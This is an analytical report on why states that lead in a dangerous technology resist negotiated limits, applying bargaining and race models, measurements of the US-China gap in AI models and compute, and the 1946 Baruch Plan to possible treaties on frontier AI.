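# Why states that hold a dangerous technology resist giving it up, and what this means for negotiated limits on AI

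## The claim, the terms and where the AI race stands

Governments have tried for more than a century to agree on limits for dangerous technologies such as battleships, nerve gas and nuclear missiles. Many attempts failed, and a familiar explanation is that a state that is ahead in a technology refuses limits because it would lose its lead. A state that is behind, on this account, negotiates only when it fears the consequences of not negotiating. People now make both claims about artificial intelligence (AI), where the United States leads and China follows. If the claims are right, appeals to a common danger will not produce an agreement, but pressure might. If they are wrong, or right only for some technologies and some limits, pressure could waste years or drive the rival to race faster.

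The claim is a hypothesis, and some cases support it while others contradict it. In this report, the leader is the state ahead in a technology, and the follower is the rival closest behind. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run them.

### What a state may refuse and what it may accept

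A limit is any agreed restriction on a technology. Relinquishment means giving up a capability one already has, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A cap lets each side keep some of its capability. According to *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020), the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty held each side to two missile-defence sites, later one, with no more than a hundred interceptors. A pause stops further development for a time but leaves existing stocks alone, as the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 did. A ban on use can allow both development and possession. Under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, states promised not to use chemical weapons in war but went on making and storing them.

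The United States signed the INF and ABM treaties while keeping thousands of nuclear warheads. The claim that "the leader refuses limits" is therefore too broad to test without first identifying which limit a state refused in each case.

For AI, relinquishment would mean deleting trained models or dismantling data centres, but most proposals would require less. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke points out that even a ceiling below what companies commonly use today would not amount to a pause, because better training data and algorithms would continue to improve the models trained within the limit. A ban on use is narrower still. In November 2024, early in the talks of 2024 to 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed on something close to such a ban when they affirmed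 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Arms control is the older name for this kind of bargain. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), defined it as military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. The definition does not require friendship or trust, and it does not require that anybody disarm. Wolfsthal, a former American arms control official, describes the nuclear treaties in the same spirit: each side accepts a constraint in order to get one from the other, and a good agreement has verification provisions that assume the partner may cheat. (Verification is the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to the deal.)

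States also come to such bargains for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, sorts them into disarmament, stability and advantage. People who blame wars on military-industrial interests seek disarmament, which means fewer weapons altogether. People who blame particular weapons seek stability by restricting those that reward striking first. People who blame particular states seek advantage through terms that bind the dangerous state more tightly than the others. Those terms can be unequal ceilings, or equal ceilings on a technology that favours that state. The naval treaties between the world wars set unequal ceilings, with Britain and the United States holding Japan to six tons of warship for every ten of their own. According to the essay, successful agreements have usually served several of these purposes at once, and the Nixon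 administration's ABM Treaty served all three.

Advantage complicates the claim that states resist giving up a dangerous technology. A leader has good reason to welcome a limit that fixes its lead in place, and we would then expect the follower to refuse.

### Two dilemmas

Two models from the theory of conflict explain how states can end up racing when both would be better off not racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, two states each choose whether to keep to a limit or to race, and neither can bind the other. The first number in each cell is what state A gets and the second is what state B gets; higher is better.

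| | B keeps to the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps to the limit, A gets 3 by also keeping to it and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by keeping to the limit and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, though neither has misjudged anything and both would have got 3 by keeping to the limit.

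The result depends on the payoffs, and the arguments about AI are largely about what those payoffs are. Suppose racing carries a risk of a disaster that would strike both states whoever caused it, and that this risk lowers each state's payoff by *h* as soon as either one races. If the other state holds back, racing is now worth 4 − *h* and holding back is worth 3, so holding back is better once *h* is greater than 1. If the other state races, racing is still better, since 2 − *h* is greater than 1 − *h* whatever *h* is. With *h* above 1, the dilemma becomes what theorists call a stag hunt or assurance game, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other does. Doubt about the other side is then a bigger obstacle to a deal than greed.

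The two states in the table are equals, but the claim is about unequal ones. A leader that expects to win an open race may value the bottom-right cell at more than 3. That leader faces no dilemma, because it prefers the race and would gain nothing from a treaty. This is the first half of the claim. A follower that expects to catch up has a similar reason to hold out. The second half of the claim is that only fear, for instance of a build-up it cannot match, will lower the follower's value for an open race enough for it to negotiate.

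The table assumes a single round in which neither state can see the other's move in time to respond. If the states face the same choice repeatedly and can observe each other, each can punish cheating by going back to the race, so both may be better off keeping to the limit. Whether they are depends largely on how well they can observe each other and how fast they can respond. The table also leaves out changes in relative power. These create the commitment problem, in which a deal can fail because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it.

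The security dilemma is a different trap, and it can arise even when neither side wants an advantage. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. They respond, and the first state ends up no safer than before and perhaps worse off. Jervis argued that how bad this gets depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Where attack is easier and the weapons look alike, even states that want only to be left alone will arm against each other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that some scholars doubt that weapons can be divided into offensive and defensive kinds, or that governments plan as if they could. For AI, the doubt about the division seems well founded, because a model that finds flaws in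 software can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them, and an outside observer cannot tell from the model which use is intended.

### What kind of dangerous technology AI is

AI has many purposes and many owners, whereas a battleship had one of each. The same general models write software, answer customers and do research. According to Brookings, China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defence and attack. A limit on frontier AI therefore reduces a state's civilian growth as well as its military strength, which was not true of a limit on nerve gas.

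Companies build most AI. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI capital investment in 2025, by Brookings' figures, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, plans to spend a little over $53 billion in three years. A second Brookings piece, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), adds that private investment drives American AI while state planning drives China's. An American president who accepted a limit would have to impose it on firms that own the technology, have borrowed against its expected earnings, and can lobby and sue. The same piece objects to the word "race" because it obscures the two countries' different goals, with the United States ahead in large models and the software around them and China ahead in AI for physical machines. The objection is fair, since which country leads depends on the field, and the labels "leader" and "follower" fit frontier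 models and compute better than they fit robots.

Frontier AI may also endanger the state that owns it, whereas a nuclear warhead in its silo mainly threatens other states. In Finke's view, the important risks of frontier AI, including autonomous systems that escape control and engineered pandemics, fall on all of humanity, whichever state develops it. If governments come to believe this, *h* in the game above is large and the leader has a reason of its own to stop. If they do not, they will see AI as like any other source of power. Finke assumes that states willing to negotiate would share the belief, which is reasonable for designing a treaty but leaves open how they would come to hold it.

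Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained numbers that make up the model and anyone can download and run it. The leading American models are closed. This difference affects relinquishment because no government can take back a model that thousands of people have copied.

### How far ahead the United States is in models

The size of the lead affects the terms each side would accept. Finke expects the signatories' incentives to be sensitive to it, and assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead. That number comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's score and counted back to the last time the best American model had scored no higher, treating scores within one point as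 equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4.

That series stops in December 2025. Later tests found similar gaps, though they vary more than the single figure suggests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute compared V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with closed models on 70 narrow tests of hacking skill. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that the two matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas open models had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on extended, multi-step attacks. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight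 models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, which is a reasonable but imperfect proxy for the Chinese gap. In the most recent assessment, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that the gap could grow to nine months under American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

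Some sources report hardly any gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. These figures conflict with the others less than they seem to, because a difference of a few per cent in score can correspond to a lag of most of a year. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index and the best American one about 154, a difference of under 6%, yet no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. The percentage also depends on where the scale happens to start, so months are a more useful measure for a treaty.

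Measuring the lead in months also has faults. The estimates are based on released models, so they leave out whatever either side keeps inside its laboratories. An average across benchmarks can also hide a wide gap in the skill that worries a rival most. On tests of cyberattack ability, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The amount of progress made in a month also varies, so a lead that shrinks in months may not have shrunk in capability. The nine-point gap between the two countries at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about eight months, while in Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models for 2026, an eight-point gap was equivalent to four.

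### How far ahead it is in compute

The gap in compute is far larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the largest AI data centres in China, which the chip maker Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite pictures, used the count to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and then estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

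The gap between the two countries may differ from the gap between these two sites. Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it, and a country could make up for small sites by building many of them. Chip production is a better guide to the national totals, and it shows a similar gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Testimony from the Hudson Institute, which advocates American dominance in AI, cites a lower estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei's output in 2026 would be only 1 or 2% of the American total.

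Neither count covers the chips that Chinese companies use but do not own. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report relaying South China Morning Post figures, puts the foreign cloud capacity that China can use remotely at about a million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger and close to that of all of Colossus 2. If the figure is roughly right, satellite pictures of Inner Mongolia do not show most of the capacity Chinese developers can train on. But rented capacity is less secure than owned capacity, because host governments could order it shut off.

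Borrowed capacity helps explain how China, with so few chips of its own, stays within months of the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. They argue that what matters for anyone considering a slowdown is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The current gap doesn't show this. If China relies largely on American models, it would slow down too, at least for a while. If it has learned to do without them, it would keep advancing and close a seven-month gap in about seven months.

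## Why a state that is ahead can lose by accepting limits

If a slowdown erased the United States' lead in AI, it would also weaken the US position in every later negotiation with China, including any over the slowdown itself. A US leader might accept the delay but still refuse the limit to preserve the country's bargaining power.

### Giving up a source of power

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models this problem with two states that repeatedly divide a territory. In each period, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. War harms both states and eliminates one of them, and each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. Territory therefore benefits a state now and also gets it better terms in the next period, because it would be more likely to win a war. Frontier AI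 is valuable in the same two ways, since the systems that earn money and speed up research also add to military strength.

Fearon found that a state in this position keeps making concessions rather than fight, even though each one leads to another demand, provided that the states can divide the territory as finely as they like and that the odds of winning a war change smoothly with territory. The proposing state asks each time for an amount just small enough that the other would rather give it up than fight. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, that a war would harm the responding state as much as losing the use of the whole territory for one period, and that each state values the next period at 90% of the present one. The proposing state then gains 1% of the territory in each period. If territory had no effect on the military odds, it would gain 10%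 at once and nothing afterwards. The effect on future power makes the responding state concede much more slowly, but it goes on conceding after it has lost 10%, and in this example it eventually disappears without a war.

The outcome depends on how much military strength a state gains with territory. If a small gain in territory brings a large gain in strength, the weaker state shrinks until little or nothing is left. If it brings only a small gain in strength, almost any starting point leads to a stable and roughly equal division. In AI, if a few months' progress adds only modestly to a state's power, the leader could let the follower come closer and expect the concessions to stop. If early progress compounds, because AI systems do more and more of the research that produces the next ones, the leader could not expect the concessions to stop.

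The peaceful result no longer holds when a small concession sharply changes the odds of winning a war. Fearon imagines two capitals at opposite ends of the territory, with a river halfway between them. A state that holds its own bank is fairly safe, but one that loses it is open to rapid conquest. If the rival is dissatisfied enough to fight for more, a state will go to war rather than give up any of its bank. Both would prefer a deal in which the rival took a little land and then stopped, but the rival cannot commit to stopping once it has crossed the river. War also follows if the territory can be divided only into discrete pieces and the states care enough about the future, because giving up even the smallest piece then changes the odds abruptly.

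For a technology, this favours limits that tighten in small steps. A leader that agreed to grow its compute a little more slowly each year could see the effect of each step before taking the next. Deleting its best models while the rival kept similar ones would be more like giving up the river bank. In Fearon's model, gradual concessions avoid a war, but the state that makes them may still end up with nothing. A leader could therefore reasonably refuse small steps if it saw no point at which they would end.

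### Promises that nobody can enforce

Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Fearon's river is one case of a more general problem. A state may be strong now but expect its rival to overtake it. To persuade that state not to use its strength, the rival must promise it a good share of the benefits for years to come. But once the rival is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it discounts the promise and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

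Powell's condition for bargaining to fail is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

State 1 is the rising state. M₁ and M₂ are what each state could secure for itself by fighting, B is the total value of everything they are dividing, and δ is the weight they put on the next period. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is what the two states together save by not fighting. A deal fails when the shift is larger than the saving.

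In the simplest case, both states are patient, war destroys a fraction *d* of everything in dispute, and the rising state's chance of winning grows by Δ. Bargaining then fails if Δ is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, a shift of more than 25 percentage points prevents a deal. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough to prevent one. Powell used this result to correct Fearon, in whose model any jump in power, however small, can lead to war between sufficiently patient states. Fearon counted the damage from war only once, so it became negligible compared with an endless future. When the damage lasts, only a large jump causes war, and Powell thought jumps of that size implausible for rivers and mountain passes.

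If we replace the war with an open AI race, *d* becomes the expected loss from racing, including the risk of catastrophe. A leader that thinks the race is fairly safe will refuse a deal that shifts power even modestly, while one that thinks it very dangerous could accept a large shift. People who expect automated AI research to produce a decisive lead are in effect predicting a far larger shift than any mountain pass could produce. Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about the size of the expected loss and the size of the shift in power, and neither has an agreed estimate.

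One objection to this account is that states can bargain over the shift in power itself. A rising state could abandon the weapons programme that would make it strong, and then it would have no future advantage to abuse. Limits on AI would do the same if they held back the follower's compute as well as the leader's. The objection holds where the leader can see the follower's restraint and the follower can't quickly reverse it. Otherwise the leader has as little reason to trust the follower's promise not to build up its strength as its promise not to abuse that strength later.

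A leading state that refuses limits also has to keep paying to stay ahead. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower considered what it would take to remain able to hurt the Soviet Union more than it could hurt the United States. If the expense went on indefinitely, Eisenhower wrote, it "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Powell uses this to identify a separate route to war, in which a state attacks because permanent deterrence would cost more than fighting. The expense of staying ahead can also make a treaty attractive to the leading state, if the treaty actually lets it spend less.

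### When a state minds its rival's gains

So far we have assumed that the leader wants power for what it can get with it. Realist scholars, who see international politics as a contest for security among states with no authority above them, add that a state will often refuse a deal that benefits it if its rival gains more. This is the problem of relative gains. A simple way to model it is to add some multiple *k* of a state's lead over its rival to its payoff, or to subtract the same multiple of the gap if the state is behind.

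In the earlier game between two equal states, racing lowers everyone's payoff by *h*, and each state prefers to hold back if the other does whenever *h* is greater than 1. A state that races alone ends up 3 points ahead of its rival. If each point of lead is worth an extra *k* to that state, *h* must exceed 1 + 3*k* before it will hold back. When *k* is one half, the threshold rises from 1 to 2.5. If *h* is between those two values, states that would have cooperated out of fear of a common disaster face a prisoner's dilemma again.

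Scholars long disputed how often this happens. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but argued that they matter much less in most other settings. When there are many states, one that rejects a profitable deal because its partner would profit more may fall behind all the others that do sign. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) then debated the question in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, where Grieco objected that Snidal had used his choice of assumptions to avoid the realist case instead of answering it. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to a rival's gains.

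Frontier AI is close to the two-state case, in which even Snidal expected concern about relative gains to hinder cooperation. Powell's later work on commitment explains this concern without assuming that states value being ahead for its own sake. A leading state that cares only about its own welfare will still mind a follower's gains if the follower could use them against it.

### An illustration with numbers

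The following numbers are invented, and they serve only to show how the parts of the argument combine. Let control over advanced AI be worth 1, and let a catastrophe be worth 0 to both states. The leader expects to win an open race with probability 0.8, and the loser of the race gets nothing. Under a deal the risk of catastrophe is 5%. Call the risk in a race *r*. A state that would get a share *s* under the deal, and that rates its own chance of winning the race at *w*, accepts if

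0.95*s* > *w*(1 − *r*)

A deal that splits control equally is worth 0.475 to the leader, while the race is worth 0.8(1 − *r*), so the leader accepts only if it puts *r* above about 41%. If the deal instead fixes the shares at 0.8 and 0.2, the leader accepts as long as it puts *r* above 5%. But if the follower thinks it has a 0.4 chance of winning, it accepts a share of 0.2 only if it puts *r* above about 53%.

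| Shares under the deal (leader / follower) | Leader accepts if the race's risk is above | Follower accepts if the race's risk is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 41% | any level |
| 0.67 / 0.33 | 21% | 21% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 5% | 53% |

The two states' estimates of their own chances add up to 1.2, so at least one of them is too optimistic. If the follower agreed that its chance was only 0.2, the deal at 0.8 and 0.2 would satisfy both at any race risk above 5%. With their current estimates, no division satisfies both until the risk passes 21%. If they agreed that the risk was 15%, they would still race because they disagree about who would win, even though a catastrophe would be three times as likely in the race as under a deal.

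The example makes a deal look easier than it is, because it assumes that two governments could divide control over AI in exact proportions and that the shares would stay where the treaty puts them. Fearon argues that the shares may shift. If the leader expects its share of 0.8 to fall quickly to 0.5, the deal is worth little more to it than an equal split, and its threshold rises from 5% back towards 41%.

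Beliefs about *r* vary enough to change whether a leader would accept an equal split. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe, and also tries a lower figure of 25%. A leader would accept an equal split if it believed the 75% figure but refuse if it believed the 25% figure. Both figures are model inputs that nobody has measured, and governments may well believe the risk is lower still. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024), which is about nuclear weapons, argues that the great powers negotiate little because their leaders see no great harm in having no agreement, and that it took the Cuban missile crisis to change this during the Cold War. Weisiger adds that officials who do want a deal have reason to hide it,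 since a rival that notices their eagerness will demand more in return.

A state may race even if it thinks the risk is high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes rivals that race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. As in the earlier game, this is rational for a state that expects its rival to race regardless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that premise. It argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that the rewards of winning may be smaller than they seem, so a state that considers both effects will find racing against its own interest. The two papers differ mainly over whether a state's decision to race affects its rival's, which is an empirical question about particular governments.

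### What a race does to safety

If each state could see how capable the other was, they would disagree less about who would win, and a deal would be easier to reach. But two models of technology races suggest that the same information can make matters worse for states that have no deal.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who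 wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*, the probability that its AI works without disaster. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity is 1 instead, the chance of disaster is 70%.

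This gives a leader a reason other than greed to oppose some limits. Suppose a weak agreement let the follower halve the gap, from 0.3 to 0.15, and left both sides free to race afterwards. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise from 40% to 70%. In this model, a limit that only narrows the gap makes the competitors more reckless. To lower the risk, a limit has to end the race, reduce the enmity or constrain the safety level itself.

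We can see how information affects the risk of disaster by comparing two teams that know neither team's capability, two that each know only their own, and two that each know their own and the other's. The percentages below come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | Neither capability known | Own capability known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters more than cutting corners (μ = 2), enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
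| Cutting corners matters more (μ = 0.5), enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, teams are safest when they know no team's capability, including their own. A team that does not know whether it is ahead or behind has less to gain by cutting corners. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when that capability is low, so great danger arises only when even the winner, and therefore every team, is weak. When teams know each other's capability, a close race is dangerous even between two strong teams. This can make full information the worst case, as the first row shows. Armstrong and colleagues also found the reverse in the second row, where enmity and the importance of capability are both low. There, teams are safer knowing every team's capability than knowing only their own.

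The model is very simple, as its authors acknowledged. The team with the highest score always wins, each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit, and only the winner's precautions matter. Each team chooses once, and the teams cannot make agreements.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the state with the better performance is certain to win. Their two states also trade safety against performance, but better performance only improves a state's odds, and a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets by how much. A state that is ahead by 0.1 after subtracting safety wins with a probability of about 52% when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

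Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners is worthwhile only if it makes victory much more likely. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with high enmity, open knowledge of both sides' capabilities was riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) was above about 6. Below that, open knowledge was safer, because states that knew they were far apart relaxed, and states that knew they were close had little to gain by cutting corners. When states knew no one's capability, including their own, the risk was still no higher than with private knowledge.

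They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. If both states run dangerous tests, each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer, and the loser's recklessness adds to the danger. This version fits AI better, because the United States and China both build and use powerful systems before anyone has won. They found that a state concerned about disaster will choose less safety against a rival that is less concerned. They used research on military casualties to connect this finding to democracies and autocracies, but that research is thin evidence for how either kind of government would treat AI.

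Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to show how the mechanism could work. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly instead of giving up the race, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about the real gap might have prevented the build-up. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed the American government that it was only slightly behind and led it to speed up a satellite programme it had not treated as urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it. They also concede that satellites carried little risk of a disaster for third parties.

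A longer lead is not safer in every model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind leaves a risky technology unused until it catches up if it is not very capable or the rivals are only moderately hostile. Between bitter enemies, a state may instead use an unsafe technology because it is behind. A leader that refused limits to stay far ahead could then provoke the accident it feared.

These results don't count against inspecting an agreed limit, because in both models states learn about each other and then compete, with no agreement to protect. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that where agreements are possible, information can let each state make its restraint depend on what it sees the other doing. The danger is greatest if two states exchange information about their capabilities, discover that they are nearly equal, and then fail to agree.

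### Resistance inside the state

A limit could benefit a state as a whole and still fail because the people who decide would lose by it. In Powell's version of this problem, a ruling faction can settle a dispute with a foreign rival or fight, and whichever faction is out of power afterwards gets only a small share of the country's wealth. Suppose the state would win a war with probability 0.8, war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, and the faction out of power gets a fifth. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of keeping power after a settlement and an 80% chance after a victory. The state as a whole would gain from any settlement that gave it more than 72% of the disputed resources, and the rival would concede up to 82%. But the ruling faction would need about 98% to prefer settling, so it fights. Its domestic opponents would gain by promising it a larger share after a settlement, but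 they cannot bind themselves to keep that promise once in office.

This proves that the mechanism is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is. The argument about agencies and AI is still conjecture. Military and intelligence services might defend AI programmes that bring them money and standing, and might exaggerate what a rival is doing. The American decision around 1970 to put several warheads on one missile (MIRV) is a better test of that idea than anything in the short history of frontier AI. Legislatures could also resist. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an American president signing an arms control agreement without a significant faction in Congress opposing it, but this is an informed guess about nuclear treaties.

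Psychology offers good evidence for loss aversion, but there is very little evidence for it in this setting. In experiments, people often weigh a loss about twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. Suppose the leader in the numerical example already thinks of its 0.8 as its own. An equal split takes 0.3 from it, and if it counts that loss double, the half share feels like 0.2. It would then refuse to sign until the race's risk passed 76%, rather than 41%. But the experimental findings may not apply to governments, and loss aversion could also make a leader more willing to sign if it thought mainly about losing its cities in a catastrophe.

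The evidence is better for companies, at least for their efforts to influence policy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of frontier AI development, expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation. Barnett adds that the people who run these companies tend to be those who believe most in the benefits of powerful AI and expect large personal rewards from building it. The paper cites several examples of lobbying and one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics, but it does not attempt to measure how often such efforts succeed.

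Barnett rates company influence as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. Investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and as more of the economy and the armed forces relies on it, the immediate losses from a limit grow. In Barnett's scheme, company influence worsens this dependence and makes states more likely to refuse international verification. Barnett would therefore let people keep using existing models under a treaty, which would leave fewer people with something to lose.

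Gan tried to estimate how much commercial rivalry matters, using a model in which three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates engineering to AI that outperforms every human expert. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest for commercial leadership closes more than nine tenths of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. At 25%, it closes 69%. Both shares fall if the calculation first makes each company count all the danger it causes. The figures depend on Gan's method, which assumes how fast the companies race and then attributes to the contest whatever speed other motives cannot explain. On those assumptions, commercial rivalry could be the main reason for haste.

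The result also suggests that companies need not oppose every limit. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and reduces the danger only a little, so it has good reason to refuse. In Gan's model, companies are better off by their own standards when a limit binds all of them. AI companies have not yet committed to such a limit in practice. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. A limit on American companies alone would still leave them afraid of being overtaken by Chinese competitors.

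## Three occasions when the nuclear leader was asked to stop

The United States led the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons for more than two decades after 1945, and three times in those years it considered stopping. In 1946 it offered to hand over its atomic bombs. Between 1949 and 1952 its advisers proposed that it not build a hydrogen bomb, and later that it not test one. From 1969 it negotiated over missiles that carry several warheads. Each time it went ahead, and the Soviet Union had the same kind of weapon within about five years.

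A leader might refuse to stop because it values its lead, because it does not believe the follower's promises, or because the two cannot agree on inspection. These obstacles need different remedies, and their importance varied from case to case.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

After Hiroshima, American officials disagreed about how long the United States would be the only country with the bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed wartime science, expected the lead to last three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected about twenty. In a secret memorandum of early 1946, the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that another great power would need five to seven years to build a bomb with foreign equipment and fifteen to twenty without it.

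The Chiefs wanted the United States to press for international control while it was still ahead, because they expected its lead to shrink and thought its concentrated industry made it an unusually good target for atomic weapons. But they saw no inspection system that would work. They wrote that even 99% effectiveness would be no guarantee, and that admitting foreign inspectors to American plants would violate accepted ideas of patent rights and commercial secrecy.

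A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, tried to design controls that avoided the weakness of inspection. Under its plan of March 1946, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Inspectors would not have to judge the purpose of a national plant, because any plant of this kind outside the authority would be illegal. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The United States would transfer its bombs and factories in phases once the authority existed.

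President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch made the proposal tougher by removing the Security Council veto over punishment for violations and calling for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. In his speech of 14 June, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he explained that a country asked to relinquish "winning weapons" needed "more than words to reassure it". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which the weapons would be given up first.

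| | Baruch, 14 June | Gromyko, 19 June |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up the authority and survey raw materials | Ban the making, keeping and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Dispose of them once control is working | Destroy them within three months |
| Inspection and control | Before disarmament | After the ban |
| Veto over punishment | Removed | Kept |

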